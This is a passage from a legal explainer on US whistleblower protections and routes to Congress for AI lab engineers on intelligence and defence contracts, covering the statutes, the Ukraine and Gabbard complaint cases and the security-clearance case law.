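This list is shorter than the exclusion in section 4701, which applies to all 18 elements of the intelligence community. DeVine describes section 3234 as covering every element except the FBI's, but the statute's definition of a contractor employee includes only people whose company works for one of the six named agencies or for a unit that the president has designated. An engineer whose lab supplies the intelligence branch of an armed service could therefore fall outside both laws if the president has not designated that branch.

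Like section 4701, section 3234 extends to employees of subcontractors and grantees, and it does not require an employee to hold a clearance or work on the project. This helps an engineer on a mixed project who loses the protection of section 4701 because her lab also has an NSA contract and her report concerns an intelligence activity. The NSA contract brings her under section 3234, even if she has never worked on it.

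Section 3234 doesn't define "contractor" or mention other transaction agreements, so a lab that supplied the NSA under one could dispute whether its staff are covered. The case for coverage looks somewhat stronger than under section 4701, because section 3234 belongs to the National Security Act, not to the acquisition laws. A company would therefore find it harder to argue that Congress meant only procurement contracts.

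### What an employee can report, and to whom

Under section 3234, an employee can report kinds of wrongdoing similar to those in section 4701, and she again needs only a reasonable belief. But section 3234 doesn't require a legal violation to relate to a contract or grant, or mismanagement to be "gross", as section 4701 does. For example, an engineer who sees analysts use her lab's model to search Americans' messages in breach of a federal rule can report the breach without showing how it relates to her company's contract.

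For contractor employees, the law specifically covers reporting evidence that a colleague accessed or shared classified information without authorisation. An engineer could use this clause to report that someone at the lab had copied classified prompts onto a system that uncleared researchers could read.

An employee keeps her protection even if she made the report orally, while off duty or long after the events, or if somebody had already disclosed the same facts. She also keeps it if she reported the problem to a person who took part in it, or if reporting was part of her normal duties. The last rule is useful to a safety evaluator whose job is to write up a model's failures.

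The list of permitted recipients differs from the one for ordinary defence contracts in ways that could easily catch an employee out.

| Recipient | Ordinary defence contract (section 4701) | Intelligence contract (section 3234) |
|---|---|---|
| Inspector general | Any | The appropriate one for the agency concerned, or the ICIG |
| Congress | Any member, or a representative of any committee | The two intelligence committees and their members |
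| Agency staff | Defense Department staff who oversee or manage the contract | A supervisor responsible for the subject, the agency head, or someone the head has designated |
| Director of National Intelligence, or a designee | No | Yes |
| Direct supervisor at the company | Only if dealing with misconduct is part of the job | Yes |
| Compliance officer at the company | Yes | Only if he or she is a supervisor responsible for the subject or in the employee's chain of command |
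| Government Accountability Office | Yes | No |
| Justice Department or other law enforcement | Yes | No |
| Court or grand jury | Yes | Only in connection with a legal complaint, appeal or grievance |

An engineer who reports a crime at the NSA to an FBI agent cannot count on legal protection, although she would be protected if she made the same report on an Army contract. A senator on the Armed Services Committee is a permitted recipient only if the senator also sits on the intelligence committee. Section 3234 also provides that nothing in it authorises punishing an employee who lawfully discloses information to Congress. An agency therefore cannot cite the section to justify a reprisal, but this provision does not itself forbid one.

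An engineer who cannot tell which law covers her is probably safest reporting to the department's inspector general. Section 4701 covers reports to any inspector general. Section 3234 covers reports to the inspector general of the "contracting agency", and it defines an agency as the whole department that contains the intelligence element. For an NSA contract, that is the Department of Defense.

Every disclosure must also be lawful, so an engineer whose direct supervisor has no clearance can tell him only the unclassified part.

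### What counts as a reprisal

Section 3234 forbids anyone with authority over a "personnel action" from taking or withholding one, or threatening to, because of a protected disclosure. The term covers hiring, promotion, discipline, transfer, suspension, dismissal, performance reviews, pay and benefits. It also covers training that could lead to advancement, and "any other significant change in duties, responsibilities, or working conditions". If a lab moved an engineer from a classified deployment to routine work at the same salary, she could argue that the move fell under that last phrase.

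Withdrawing a clearance does not appear on the list. A separate statute, section 3341(j) of Title 50, deals with reprisals of that kind.

Section 3234 has the same rule as section 4701 on reprisals requested by an official. If an NSA officer asks a lab to remove a troublesome engineer, the request gives the lab no defence, but a binding order may give it one.

### From the agency's inspector general to an external panel

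Section 3234 contains no complaint procedure. It directs the president to provide for enforcement through procedures as close as possible to those for ordinary federal whistleblowers. In practice, the intelligence agencies use the process that PPD-19 set up for their own employees.

An agency employee first reports a reprisal to her agency's inspector general, according to *What Are My IC Protections?*, a whistleblower guide from the Office of the Director of National Intelligence. A contractor employee would normally go to the inspector general of the agency her company supplies. She can also try the Inspector General of the Intelligence Community, who may investigate reprisal complaints from any intelligence contractor.

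The inspector general can recommend a remedy to the head of the agency. Under PPD-19, remedies for government employees may include reinstatement, back pay, legal costs and compensatory damages, as far as the law allows. The agency head must "carefully consider" the recommendation but does not have to follow it. Neither PPD-19 nor section 3234 sets a deadline for the investigation, whereas an inspector general normally has 180 days under section 4701.

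Perry questioned whether this first review would be impartial, since it takes place inside the agency the complainant accuses. An inspector general has some independence from the agency's managers, and few other investigators could examine evidence from a classified project. But the head of the agency decides whether to act on the findings, and may have approved the reported conduct.

A complainant who has exhausted the agency's own process and lost can ask for an external review panel. PPD-19 created these panels, and Congress wrote them into statute in December 2019 at 50 U.S.C. § 3236. (DeVine credits a 2022 act, but the official text gives the earlier date.) Under ODNI's guide, she has 60 calendar days from the agency's final written decision to send her request to the ICIG.

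She has no right to a panel. The ICIG decides whether to convene one, and the statute sets no test or deadline for that decision. If the ICIG convenes a panel, he or she normally chairs it and picks two other members from the inspectors general of 11 listed departments and agencies. An inspector general cannot sit on a case about his or her own agency's decision.

The panel has 270 days from when the ICIG convenes it. If it finds a reprisal, it "may recommend" that the agency head take corrective action. The agency head then has 90 days to give the recommendation "full consideration" and to tell the panel and the Director of National Intelligence what he or she has done. If the agency head doesn't reply, the Director must notify the president, but a reply that refuses the recommendation satisfies the statute.

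Suppose the NSA's inspector general rejects an engineer's complaint in a final decision on 1 March 2027. The engineer must ask for a panel by 30 April. If the ICIG convenes one on 1 June, the panel has until 26 February 2028 to finish. If the panel finds for her on that day and sends its recommendation at once, the agency head must respond by 26 May 2028, nearly 15 months after the decision she challenged, and can still reject the recommendation.

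Congress can see part of the process. The ICIG must report to the intelligence committees at least once a year on what the panels recommended and how agency heads responded, so an agency that often rejected the recommendations could expect questions. The Director of National Intelligence can stop an ICIG investigation or review to protect vital national security interests, but must explain the decision to those committees within seven days.

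### Can she go to court?

These rules do not let the complainant go to court. Section 3234 gives her no right to sue, and section 3236 provides no appeal from a panel or an agency head. PPD-19 ends with a statement that it creates no right "enforceable at law or in equity by any party against the United States" or any other person. A judge might in theory find an implied right to sue in section 3234, but that seems unlikely because Congress expressly assigned its enforcement to the president.

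Most other federal whistleblowers are in a better position. A government employee outside the intelligence agencies can take a reprisal claim to the Merit Systems Protection Board, an independent body that can order reinstatement and back pay, and then appeal to a federal court. An engineer covered by section 4701 can sue her employer before a jury.

An intelligence contractor's employee can still sue under the False Claims Act if the lab fired her for trying to stop a false claim for payment, though the state secrets privilege could end her suit. The Act would not help an engineer who reported unlawful surveillance that involved no false claim.

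### When a private company committed the reprisal

The process works best for government employees, because the recommendation goes to the head of the agency that employs them. The agency head can order an analyst's reinstatement but has no such authority over an engineer fired by a private lab.

Under section 4701, the agency head can order a contractor to reinstate an employee with back pay, and a court can enforce that order. Section 3234 bans the same kind of retaliation by intelligence contractors but contains no matching power. Section 3236 doesn't supply one either. For an "employee or former employee", a panel may recommend that the agency restore the person's position or reconsider his or her access to classified information. In "any other case", it may recommend "such other action" as it considers appropriate. Contractor employees probably fall into this last group, since section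 3234 treats them separately from employees. The wording is broad, but the recommendation goes to the agency, and the statute gives the agency no power to order the company to carry it out.

As a customer, the agency can put pressure on the lab. Depending on the contract, it might raise the reprisal with the lab's management, record it when it assesses the lab's performance, or decline to renew. This could persuade a lab that depends on government work. Pressure is less likely to work when the agency depends on the lab's model, or when the engineer's report embarrassed the agency as well as the lab.

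An agency can do more if its own officials caused the harm. If an NSA manager asked the lab to take the engineer off a project, the agency head could withdraw the request and let her return to the site. The lab would still have to decide whether to give her back her old job.

### Are the directives still in force?

PPD-19 and ICD 120 appear to be in force. ODNI's guide lists them, along with federal law, as the sources of protection for intelligence whistleblowers. ICD 120 is also on the current list in ODNI's *Intelligence Community Directives*, though ODNI notes there that the community's policies are under review "for compliance with Executive direction". ODNI doesn't say which directives might change.

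ICD 120 is out of date. It was last amended in 2016, two years before Congress protected contractor employees from dismissal for whistleblowing. The directive still protects them only against reprisals involving their security clearances, so an engineer who relied on it alone would underestimate her rights. It also gives external review panels 180 days, while the statute now allows 270.

A president can revoke PPD-19 at any time, as Perry noted. Sections 3234 and 3236 would survive, because only Congress can repeal them. But section 3234 relies on the president for its enforcement, so if a president revoked the directive without replacing it, the ban would remain but it would be unclear how an agency had to handle a complaint.

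Since 2022, the intelligence authorization acts, in which Congress sets policy for the agencies each year, have made only small changes to whistleblower protection. The act passed in December 2024 clarified which inspectors general may receive a disclosure. The following year's act, part of the U.S. Congress' *National Defense Authorization Act for Fiscal Year 2026* (2025), has no section on whistleblower protection. PolicyRisk's *Prohibited personnel practices in the intelligence community*, a copy of section 3234 updated in April 2026, shows that the 2025 act changed only a cross-reference in a note to the section.

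Congress is now working on the act for fiscal year 2027. The Senate Intelligence Committee's *Intelligence Authorization Act for Fiscal Year 2027* (2026) has one section on whistleblowers, about delays in the security instructions they need before contacting Congress. Its table of contents lists no change to reprisal complaints or external panels. The House Intelligence Committee had approved its own bill by late July, according to *House FY2027 Intelligence Authorization Act Focuses on AI, Oversight and OSINT* (Vance, 2026).

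Some people protected by these rules may not know about them. ICD 120 requires the heads of intelligence agencies to inform employees of their whistleblower protections when they start work and every year after. Wagner (August 2026) reported in *Watchdog* that the NSA's non-disclosure agreements did not comply with whistleblower law and that the agency routinely failed to educate workers about their rights. Contractor staff may be told even less, since on DeVine's reading, PPD-19's training requirement excludes them. A lab engineer posted to the NSA might sign the agency's non-disclosure agreement without being told about section 3234.

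## How can a classified concern reach Congress?

Section 3234 protects an intelligence contractor's employee who goes to the congressional intelligence committees, but only if her disclosure is lawful. If the facts are classified, she can't just call a senator's office, but the ICWPA gives her a lawful route through an inspector general and then the head of the agency. The act's main provisions are now in section 416 of Title 5 of the U.S. Code, and parallel provisions cover the ICIG and the CIA's inspector general.

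The route through the agency is a compromise. In 1998 the Senate passed a bill that would have let intelligence employees take classified evidence of wrongdoing straight to Congress. The Clinton administration objected that the president has constitutional authority to control such information. Congress settled on a procedure that gives the agency notice and a chance to comment. According to DeVine, Congress noted at the time that the lack of any procedure "may have impaired the flow of information" to the intelligence committees.

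### What is an "urgent concern"?

The procedure is only for an urgent concern, which section 416 defines as any of the following:

- a serious or flagrant problem, abuse, violation of law or executive order, or deficiency in the funding, administration or operations of an intelligence activity involving classified information
- a false statement to Congress, or a wilful withholding from Congress, on an important fact about an intelligence activity
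- a reprisal, or a threat of one, against an employee for reporting an urgent concern

An "urgent concern" must relate to an intelligence activity, but it doesn't have to be urgent. An engineer could report that NSA analysts were using her lab's model to search Americans' messages unlawfully, or that an official had falsely told a congressional committee that safety tests had been run. A model that regularly invented details in intelligence reports might count as a serious "deficiency", even if nobody had broken a law.

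The first category excludes "differences of opinions concerning public policy matters". An engineer who thinks no intelligence agency should use AI to choose surveillance targets has a policy objection. If the agency's rules require a human to approve each target and analysts skip that step, she has something closer to an urgent concern.

### Which lab employees can use the procedure?

An employee of a contractor to the NSA, DIA, NGA or NRO can take an urgent concern to the Department of Defense's inspector general, or to the inspector general of the agency concerned, who acts as the department's designee. An employee of any "contractor to the intelligence community" can go to the Inspector General of the Intelligence Community (ICIG). Employees of FBI contractors have a separate route through the Justice Department's inspector general. Former employees can report what happened while they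 worked there, so an engineer who has resigned from a lab in protest can still use the procedure.

More people can take a concern to the ICIG than section 3234 protects from reprisal. Section 3234 may not cover a lab engineer whose company supplies only an armed service's intelligence branch, but she can use the ICWPA because that branch belongs to the intelligence community. She would have a lawful way to inform Congress but possibly no remedy if the lab dismissed her for it.

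Under this wording, an employee's eligibility depends on what the company does, not on which project she works on. Working on a contract with the Chief Digital and Artificial Intelligence Office, which is not an intelligence element, doesn't by itself allow an engineer to use the procedure. She can use it if her lab also supplies an intelligence agency and her concern is about an intelligence activity. OpenAI says its February agreement excludes the NSA and the other defence intelligence agencies, which suggests that the agreement alone would not bring its engineers within the ICWPA.

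Section 416 also helps people without a clearance. For example, a safety researcher might receive a bug report that a colleague has carelessly filled with classified prompts. She may disclose the material to the inspector general of an intelligence element, and if she follows the security procedures, the law treats her disclosure as authorised regardless of her non-disclosure agreement. She still may not copy the material, take it home or store it on her laptop. The provision refers to inspectors general "of an element of the intelligence community", which plainly includes the NSA's but perhaps not the Department of Defense's, since the department as a whole is not an intelligence element. She should ask how to deliver the material before she sends anything.

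### From the complaint to the committees

The table follows a complaint about an NSA project.

| Step | Time limit |
|---|---|
| The engineer gives a written complaint to the NSA's inspector general, who passes it to the Department of Defense's inspector general. | 7 days from receipt |
| The department's inspector general decides whether the complaint appears credible and sends the decision and the complaint to the agency head. | 14 days after she confirms that she intends to report to Congress |
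| The agency head forwards everything to the two intelligence committees, with any comments. | 7 days from receipt |
| The inspector general tells her about each action taken on the complaint. | 3 days after the action |

If the engineer can't put the complaint in writing, the inspector general must make a written record of what she says. She should state clearly that she wants the complaint to go to Congress, because under the current text the 14 days run from when she confirms this. In 2022 DeVine described them as running from receipt of the complaint. If the engineer reports a problem without mentioning Congress, she may be waiting for the end of a 14-day period that has not started.

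The statute lets the agency head add comments to a credible complaint but not reject it. An agency head who sees a conflict of interest returns the complaint to the inspector general. The inspector general then sends it to the Director of National Intelligence and, if the agency is part of the Department of Defense, also to the Secretary of Defense. But the agency head decides whether a conflict exists, and section 416 provides no substitute recipient when the complaint is about the Director.

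The engineer may contact the committees directly if the inspector general does not find her complaint credible or passes it on inaccurately. She must first send the agency head, through the inspector general, a statement of her complaint and notice that she plans to contact the committees. She must then obtain and follow the agency head's directions on how to do so securely. The statute sets no deadline for those directions, so an agency head can delay her indefinitely by never issuing them.

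The direct route also has a gap. A whistleblower can use the route when the inspector general rejects or distorts a complaint, but not when the inspector general handles it correctly and the agency head then withholds it from Congress. Courts can't fix either problem, because section 416 bars judicial review of what the agency head and the inspector general do under the procedure.

Once a whistleblower has filed a complaint, she may tell any member or staffer of the intelligence committees that she filed it, with which inspector general, and on what date. She may not reveal its contents this way, but the committee can then ask about the complaint if it is delayed.

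### The Ukraine complaint of 2019

The best-known test of the procedure began on 12 August 2019, when a member of the intelligence community filed a complaint with the ICIG, Michael Atkinson. It alleged that President Trump had used a phone call on 25 July to press Ukraine's president to investigate Joe Biden, a likely opponent in the next election. Atkinson found the complaint credible, judged it an urgent concern and sent it on 26 August to the acting Director of National Intelligence, Joseph Maguire. Maguire had until 2 September to forward it to the committees but did not do so.

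Maguire had consulted the White House because the call might be subject to executive privilege, the president's power to keep some communications confidential. He had also asked the Justice Department's Office of Legal Counsel, whose opinions the executive branch treats as binding. The office concluded that the complaint was not an urgent concern. The ICIG's statute, unlike the general one, covered only intelligence activities "within the responsibility and authority of the Director of National Intelligence", and in the office's view a president's diplomatic call was not one of them. DeVine notes that the office did not think the general definition helped the whistleblower either, arguing that it omits those words only because it has to serve several inspectors general.

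Atkinson disagreed. He argued that the complaint was about foreign interference in an American election, and that protecting elections from such interference was among the Director's most important responsibilities. Nearly 70 inspectors general later signed a letter asking the Office of Legal Counsel to withdraw or change its opinion, partly because they feared it would deter other whistleblowers.

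Congress learned of the complaint from Atkinson, who told the intelligence committees on 9 September that it existed but did not describe it. The House committee subpoenaed Maguire four days later. The committees received the complaint on 25 September, 23 days late, after newspapers had reported the dispute and the House had begun an impeachment inquiry. The next day, Maguire told the House committee that he believed the whistleblower and Atkinson had acted in good faith, and that the legal opinion had bound him.

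The whistleblower had followed the procedure but did not meet the statute's conditions for going to the committees directly, because Atkinson, the inspector general, had found the complaint credible and passed it on accurately. The complaint still reached Congress because Atkinson was willing to alert it and a committee chairman was willing to make the dispute public. A complaint about a procurement failure at the NSA would probably not attract the same effort.

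In March 2022 Congress gave inspectors general "sole authority" to determine whether a complaint is an urgent concern. DeVine says this resolved the uncertainty over their independence, and it does answer the argument that prevailed in 2019. But section 416 doesn't currently contain those words, so an agency might try the old argument on a complaint that came through the Department of Defense's inspector general. The agency would have to explain why Congress would want a different rule there. The amendment also provides no way to force an agency head to forward a complaint.

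The 2019 case exposed a second weakness, which is that the law only partly protects a whistleblower's anonymity. Trump and some of his allies demanded the whistleblower's name. As DeVine explains, an inspector general may not disclose a complainant's identity without consent unless disclosure is unavoidable during the investigation or is made to a Justice Department official deciding whether to prosecute. This duty binds only the inspector general, so it doesn't stop a journalist or a member of Congress from publishing a name. Lab staff face a greater risk than most intelligence employees because only a handful of engineers may have worked on a project, and the details of a technical complaint may reveal which of them wrote it.

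### The complaint about Tulsi Gabbard

A more recent case concerned the security directions. In May 2025 an intelligence official filed a complaint with the ICIG's office about the Director of National Intelligence, Tulsi Gabbard. The public learned of it on 2 February 2026, when the Wall Street Journal reported that it had still not reached Congress. The complaint was so highly classified that officials had kept it in a safe.

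The ICIG, Christopher Fox, outlined the allegations in a letter to lawmakers that week. The official alleged that somebody had restricted the distribution of a highly classified intelligence report for political purposes, and that an intelligence agency's lawyers had failed to refer a possible crime to the Justice Department, also for political purposes. Fox's predecessor, acting inspector general Tamara Johnson, had decided in June 2025 that the first allegation did not appear credible, but she had been unable to assess the second. Fox wrote that he would probably not have treated the matter as an urgent concern.

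Johnson's decision allowed the whistleblower to go directly to the committees, but only with security directions from Gabbard, the subject of the complaint. The whistleblower's lawyer, Andrew Bakaj, wrote to Gabbard in November 2025 accusing her of holding the complaint back. In early February, more than eight months after the complaint was filed, Fox delivered it by hand to members of the "Gang of Eight", the congressional leaders who receive the most sensitive intelligence.

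Gabbard denied hiding anything. She said that she had never possessed the complaint and that Fox had told her only on 4 December that she needed to provide directions. She also said that no deadline applied to a complaint the inspector general had not found credible. Fox attributed the delay partly to the complaint's complex classification, a government shutdown and changes of leadership. Senator Mark Warner, the senior Democrat on the Senate Intelligence Committee, argued that the law required delivery within 21 days. The committee's Republican chairman, Tom Cotton, reviewed the complaint, agreed that it was not credible and said that officials had handled it properly.

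The statute partly supports both Warner and Gabbard. Under section 416, an inspector general decides whether a complaint appears credible and "upon making such a determination" sends it to the agency head, who has seven days to forward it to Congress. Read literally, "such a determination" includes a finding that the complaint is not credible, which supports Warner. But the statute would then hardly need a separate direct route to Congress for complaints that the inspector general does not find credible, and DeVine describes the duty to forward complaints as applying only to credible ones. Gabbard is right that the direct route has no deadline.

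The allegations therefore remain largely untested in public, and Johnson's finding gives some reason to doubt at least the first. The delay is a problem even if the complaint was baseless. Congress created the direct route so that the committees could judge for themselves whether an inspector general was right to reject a complaint, but in this case the accused official controlled when they could do so.

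### If the customer is an ordinary military office

A lab engineer who works only for an ordinary military office has no ICWPA procedure to follow, but under section 4701 she can choose any member or committee of Congress. The obvious choices are the House and Senate Armed Services Committees, which oversee the Department of Defense, and the Appropriations subcommittees that control its budget. All have some staff with security clearances and access to rooms for discussing classified material.

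Section 4701 gives an engineer no right to disclose classified information, and no statute provides a way to report classified concerns to the Armed Services Committees like the one the ICWPA provides for the intelligence committees. Members of Congress don't need clearances, but the executive branch maintains that it decides which secrets they see and how. An engineer who took a classified test report to a senator could therefore have no protection except the senator's goodwill.

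She can split the report in two. Suppose she discovers that a lab has hidden the error rate of a model that identifies military vehicles. She gives the full evidence to cleared investigators working for the department's inspector general. She then tells the committee's staff, in unclassified terms, that she has reported false test results on a defence AI contract, and the committee can ask the department for a classified briefing. Even an outline can reveal too much if the contract's existence is secret, so she should check the wording with the inspector general's office before contacting the staff.

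An inspector general can also initiate a report to Congress. The general law on inspectors general requires them to report "particularly serious or flagrant" problems to the head of the department, who has seven days to send the report to the appropriate committees. This resembles the last stage of the ICWPA, except that the inspector general decides whether to use it and an employee has no right to insist.

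### When Congress asks the company

A committee that hears from an engineer will probably want documents from her employer. On 20 November 2026, President Trump signed an executive order that gives the White House a say in how the company responds. Its main requirement is that contractors and subcontractors notify the White House and the relevant agency of any "pending or future congressional request" about their communications or work with the executive branch (quoted in Higham, 2026, *Trump tightens grip on information shared with Congress*).

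Contractors must also follow instructions to withhold communications that the White House or the agency considers privileged. If a company disobeys, agencies must consider cancelling its contracts or suspending or barring it from future work, though Higham notes that no penalty is automatic. Inquisitr's *Trump orders contractors to notify White House before responding to Congress* (2026) adds that agencies must hold contractors responsible for their subcontractors' compliance, and that the Office of Management and Budget must write guidance on how the order will work.

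Executive privilege is different from classification, so the White House could claim it over an unclassified email in which an officer asks a lab to loosen its model's safety filters. ABC News' *Trump orders federal contractors to check with White House before responding* (2026), an Associated Press report, points out that presidents of both parties have used the privilege to resist Congress and that it is "far from absolute". Committees can challenge a claim of privilege in court, but this is often slow.

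In defence of the order, the administration argues that officials will stop sharing sensitive information with contractors if they can't rely on it staying confidential, which would harm government programmes. It accuses "certain congressional leaders" of harassing private companies that work for the government. It also says that a contractor and the executive branch waste taxpayers' money when they fight the same congressional request separately. The timing suggests a further motive, because Democrats had won both chambers of Congress on 3 November and, as ABC News reported, had made government contracts one of their main targets for investigation.

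The confidentiality concern has some merit for a classified AI project, since a lab's files may contain operational plans that a committee doesn't need to see. But the order also covers other material, and it lets the party under investigation give instructions about the evidence. If a committee asked OpenAI or Google for its classified-network agreement, the company would now have to tell the White House and could lose its contracts for handing over something the White House wanted withheld.

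Jessica Tillipman (2026), a procurement law specialist at George Washington University, argues in *Trump's new contractor executive order is an affront to Congress' oversight authority* that companies must choose between "an existential risk to their business today and contempt proceedings tomorrow". She told Will (2026), in *Government contractors must alert White House of congressional requests, order says*, that the order was "clearly unconstitutional".

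Tillipman also wrote that the whistleblower laws protect people from reprisal for disclosing misconduct to Congress, but don't protect a contractor from losing its business because it complied with a committee's request. A lab that cooperated with an investigation could not rely on section 4701 as a defence against the government.

The same distinction helps an individual employee. The order's duties fall on contractors and subcontractors, and apply when Congress makes a request. An engineer who approaches a committee on her own initiative is neither a contractor nor answering a request, and none of the news reports describes a duty on individual employees to notify anyone. An executive order also can't repeal a statute, so sections 416, 3234 and 4701 still apply, and section 4701 has no exception for executive privilege.

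The order's broader statements are less reassuring. According to Will, its stated purpose is to prevent "unauthorized disclosure, including to members of Congress". Inquisitr reports that the order also denies Congress any right to privileged information, including exchanges between government employees and contractors, until the executive branch has a chance to claim the privilege. Section 3234 requires a disclosure to be "lawful", and an agency might cite these passages to argue that an employee's disclosure of such an exchange was not. The argument looks weak, since Congress wrote that section to protect disclosures to its own intelligence committees, but an employee could spend a long time defeating it.

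The more immediate risk is that a committee's follow-up could identify her. If the committee writes to the lab about her report, the lab must tell the White House and the agency about the letter. A request for the results of one test on one model could point to the few people who knew about them. The committee can reduce this risk by requesting a wider range of documents or questioning several companies at once. If it writes to the engineer herself, it is less clear whether the order applies, because her evidence would concern the contractor's work but the request would not be addressed to the contractor.

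Lab managers may also apply the order more broadly than it requires, for example by telling staff to send every contact with Congress through the legal department. This could make employees think they need permission to blow the whistle, which they don't. A lab that fired an engineer for making a protected report to a member of Congress could not easily use the order as a defense, because the order tells the lab to withhold documents, not to punish employees.

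The order may not even apply to every lab. The White House's *Protecting the Executive's Privileges and Enhancing Efficiencies in Federal Contracting* (2026) rests partly on the Federal Property and Administrative Services Act, which presidents use to set policy for government purchasing. A lab whose only agreement is an "other transaction" could argue that it isn't a federal contractor for this purpose. But it would have to dispute this with its own customer, and few companies that watched the government blacklist Anthropic will want to.

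Reports in the days after the signing predicted legal challenges but identified no lawsuit. A lawsuit may have to wait until an agency orders a company to defy a subpoena, which is unlikely before the new Congress begins in January. An earlier sign could come on 10 December, when Larry Ellison of Oracle, one of the eight suppliers for the classified networks, is due to testify to Congress. The hearing is about health records at the Department of Veterans Affairs, but the order covers that work too.

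## Can an employee challenge the loss of a security clearance?

If the government revokes the security clearance of an engineer who blew the whistle, she can no longer do classified work, and her lab can give that as its reason for dismissing her. To show that she was really dismissed for her report, she would usually need a court to examine why she lost the clearance, which American courts almost always refuse to do.

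### The Egan rule

The refusal goes back to the case of Thomas Egan, who was not a whistleblower. In November 1981 he started work as a labourer at a Navy base in Bremerton, Washington, that repaired nuclear-armed Trident submarines. Every job there required a clearance. In February 1983 the Navy told him that it intended to deny him one, citing convictions for assault and for being a felon in possession of a gun, two earlier gun convictions that he had not listed on his job application, and his statements about past drinking problems. Egan answered that he had paid his debt to society, that he had not understood the form to ask about convictions more than seven years old, and that alcohol had not been a problem for three years. The Navy denied the clearance and, having no other work for him at the base, dismissed him in July.

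As a federal employee, Egan could appeal to the Merit Systems Protection Board. The Supreme Court had to decide only whether the Board, when reviewing a dismissal, could also review the substance of the clearance decision behind it. In *Department of the Navy v. Egan* (1988), Justice Blackmun wrote for a five-to-three majority that it could not. The Board could check whether the Navy had actually denied the clearance, whether the job needed one, whether the Navy had followed the required procedures, and whether it could feasibly have moved Egan to other work.

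Blackmun reasoned that the president, as commander in chief, has power over access to national security information that does not depend on any act of Congress. He also stressed that a clearance decision is a prediction about whether someone might give away secrets, perhaps under pressure, and that officials may refuse a blameless person because he has close relatives in a hostile country. He thought an "outside nonexpert body" could not sensibly decide how much risk was acceptable.

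The two bodies also used different standards of proof. Officials grant a clearance only when it is "clearly consistent with the interests of the national security", so a doubtful case should end in denial. The Board requires an agency to show that its case is more likely than not correct. Under that test, an employee could win back a clearance despite officials' real doubts about him.

Justice Byron White, writing for the three dissenters, pointed out that Congress had created a separate procedure for dismissing employees on national security grounds, with a hearing inside the agency. The Navy had chosen not to use it. The main danger for whistleblowers is one that White warned about. After the majority's decision, an employee could not demand a hearing even if the agency had branded him a security risk because of "false allegations".

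Blackmun's majority opinion left Congress some room by saying that courts hold back in this field "unless Congress specifically has provided otherwise". But lower courts have mostly widened the rule, as *Fifth Circuit Holds It Lacks Subject Matter Jurisdiction to Review False Claims*, an analysis by the law firm Jenner & Block, describes. Courts first applied *Egan* to federal employees who said they had lost a clearance because of discrimination. Three appeals courts then held that judges also cannot review an agency's decision to open a security investigation, because it is too closely tied to the final decision. In April 2026 another appeals court held that if an agency leaves an application undecided until the job offer lapses, the delay counts as a denial and judges cannot review the reason for it.

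All those employees worked for the government, whereas lab engineers work for private companies. For a long time, it was unclear how far a company could rely on the same rule.

### Johnson v. Raytheon

Dana Johnson, an engineer at the defence contractor Raytheon, worked on advanced sensors for the Navy in a special access programme, which has tighter restrictions than ordinary classified work. He came to believe that Raytheon was making fraudulent statements to the Navy, and he told his supervisors. According to Johnson, the company then began to monitor him and made false accusations about him to the Navy. The Navy investigated, found that he had committed security violations and revoked his top-secret clearance. Raytheon carried out its own disciplinary investigation, based on the Navy's findings, and fired him.

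Johnson sued under the False Claims Act's ban on retaliation, arguing that Raytheon's reasons for watching him, reporting him and firing him were all pretexts. In early 2024 the Fifth Circuit, the federal appeals court that covers Texas, held 2–1 that it had no power to consider this argument. The majority wrote that a court would have to question the Navy's reasons for revoking the clearance to decide whether Raytheon's reasons were genuine. It considered such questioning just as improper in a suit against a company as in a suit against the government.

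Johnson also said that Raytheon could have moved him to a project that did not require a clearance. The majority answered that he had offered no evidence on whether a transfer was feasible.

The court could still review one of Johnson's claims, that Raytheon had told him not to report problems to the Navy, because it did not depend on the clearance. The court rejected this claim. According to Justia's case summary, *Johnson v. Raytheon* (2024), the judges thought such an instruction would not have dissuaded a reasonable worker from going to the Navy. This result is discouraging for employees, since telling an engineer not to talk to the customer is one of the simplest ways to keep a problem quiet.

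Judge Stephen Higginson dissented, writing that the majority's approach would "essentially immunize government contractors from any liability" when an employee has lost a clearance. He noted that contractors employ more than 2.9 million people with access to classified information. Johnson asked the full court to rehear the case, and it refused on 19 March 2024.

No court decided whether Raytheon had lied about Johnson. The Navy's finding that he broke security rules counts against him, and his account of the company's motives remains an allegation. But the ruling creates a bad incentive whether or not he was right. A company that fires a whistleblower outright may have to justify the firing to a jury, but if it reports her for a security violation and waits for the government to revoke her clearance, it may never have to explain the report or the dismissal.

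According to Jenner & Block, *Johnson* was apparently the first reported decision to block a False Claims Act reprisal suit in this way. The same reasoning would probably apply to a suit under section 4701, because that law also requires a court to ask why the company acted.

### What a court can still ask the company

*Johnson* binds only the federal courts in the Fifth Circuit. SpaceX, which now includes xAI, has its headquarters in Texas, so the decision could matter to its staff. OpenAI, Anthropic and Google are based in California, where federal courts follow the Ninth Circuit. That court has been more willing to examine private employers' actions.

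In *Zeinali v. Raytheon* (2011), an engineer did not dispute the government's decision to deny him a clearance. He argued that his job had never really required one and that Raytheon was using the denial as a pretext for discrimination. He also had evidence that the company had kept other engineers after they lost their clearances. The Ninth Circuit let the case proceed because a court could compare how Raytheon treated its engineers without examining why the government had denied his clearance. In *Dubuque v. Boeing* (2019), the Eighth Circuit similarly held that it could hear a dismissed contractor employee's claim because it did not have to examine the clearance decision, but he lost because he had not stated a valid claim.

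This argument should work better against AI labs than against traditional contractors. Egan's base had no job for a man without a clearance, but most of a large lab's work is commercial and unclassified. If a lab fired an engineer after the government revoked her clearance, but had moved two colleagues who also lost theirs to its commercial products, she could ask a court why it treated her differently. She would need evidence of this kind, which Johnson lacked. Arguing only that the lab should have found her other work may fail, since the Third Circuit has held that a federal agency had no legal obligation to transfer an employee who lost his clearance.

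Courts can review some company security decisions that are not clearance decisions. Roman Gonzales guarded the Idaho National Laboratory, where the government stores spent nuclear fuel, for the contractor Battelle. The company revoked his fitness-for-duty certification and dismissed him, and a jury found that it had broken disability law. Battelle argued that no court could review the decision. The Ninth Circuit disagreed in *Gonzales v. Battelle Energy Alliance, LLC*, an April 2026 opinion by Judge Christen. The law firm Pillsbury explains that the court distinguished the certification from a security clearance. By the same logic, a lab that keeps its own list of staff trusted with sensitive projects should have to defend in court a decision to remove someone from the list.

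An exception applies when the government delegates the access decision to the company. In *Beattie v. Boeing* (1994), the Tenth Circuit saw "no compelling reason" to treat a contractor's decision under delegated authority differently from the agency's own. The Ninth Circuit has called such cases rare. An engineer who loses access to a project should therefore find out whether the decision was made by her manager, by the department, or by her manager acting with the department's authority.

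### Knowingly false reports

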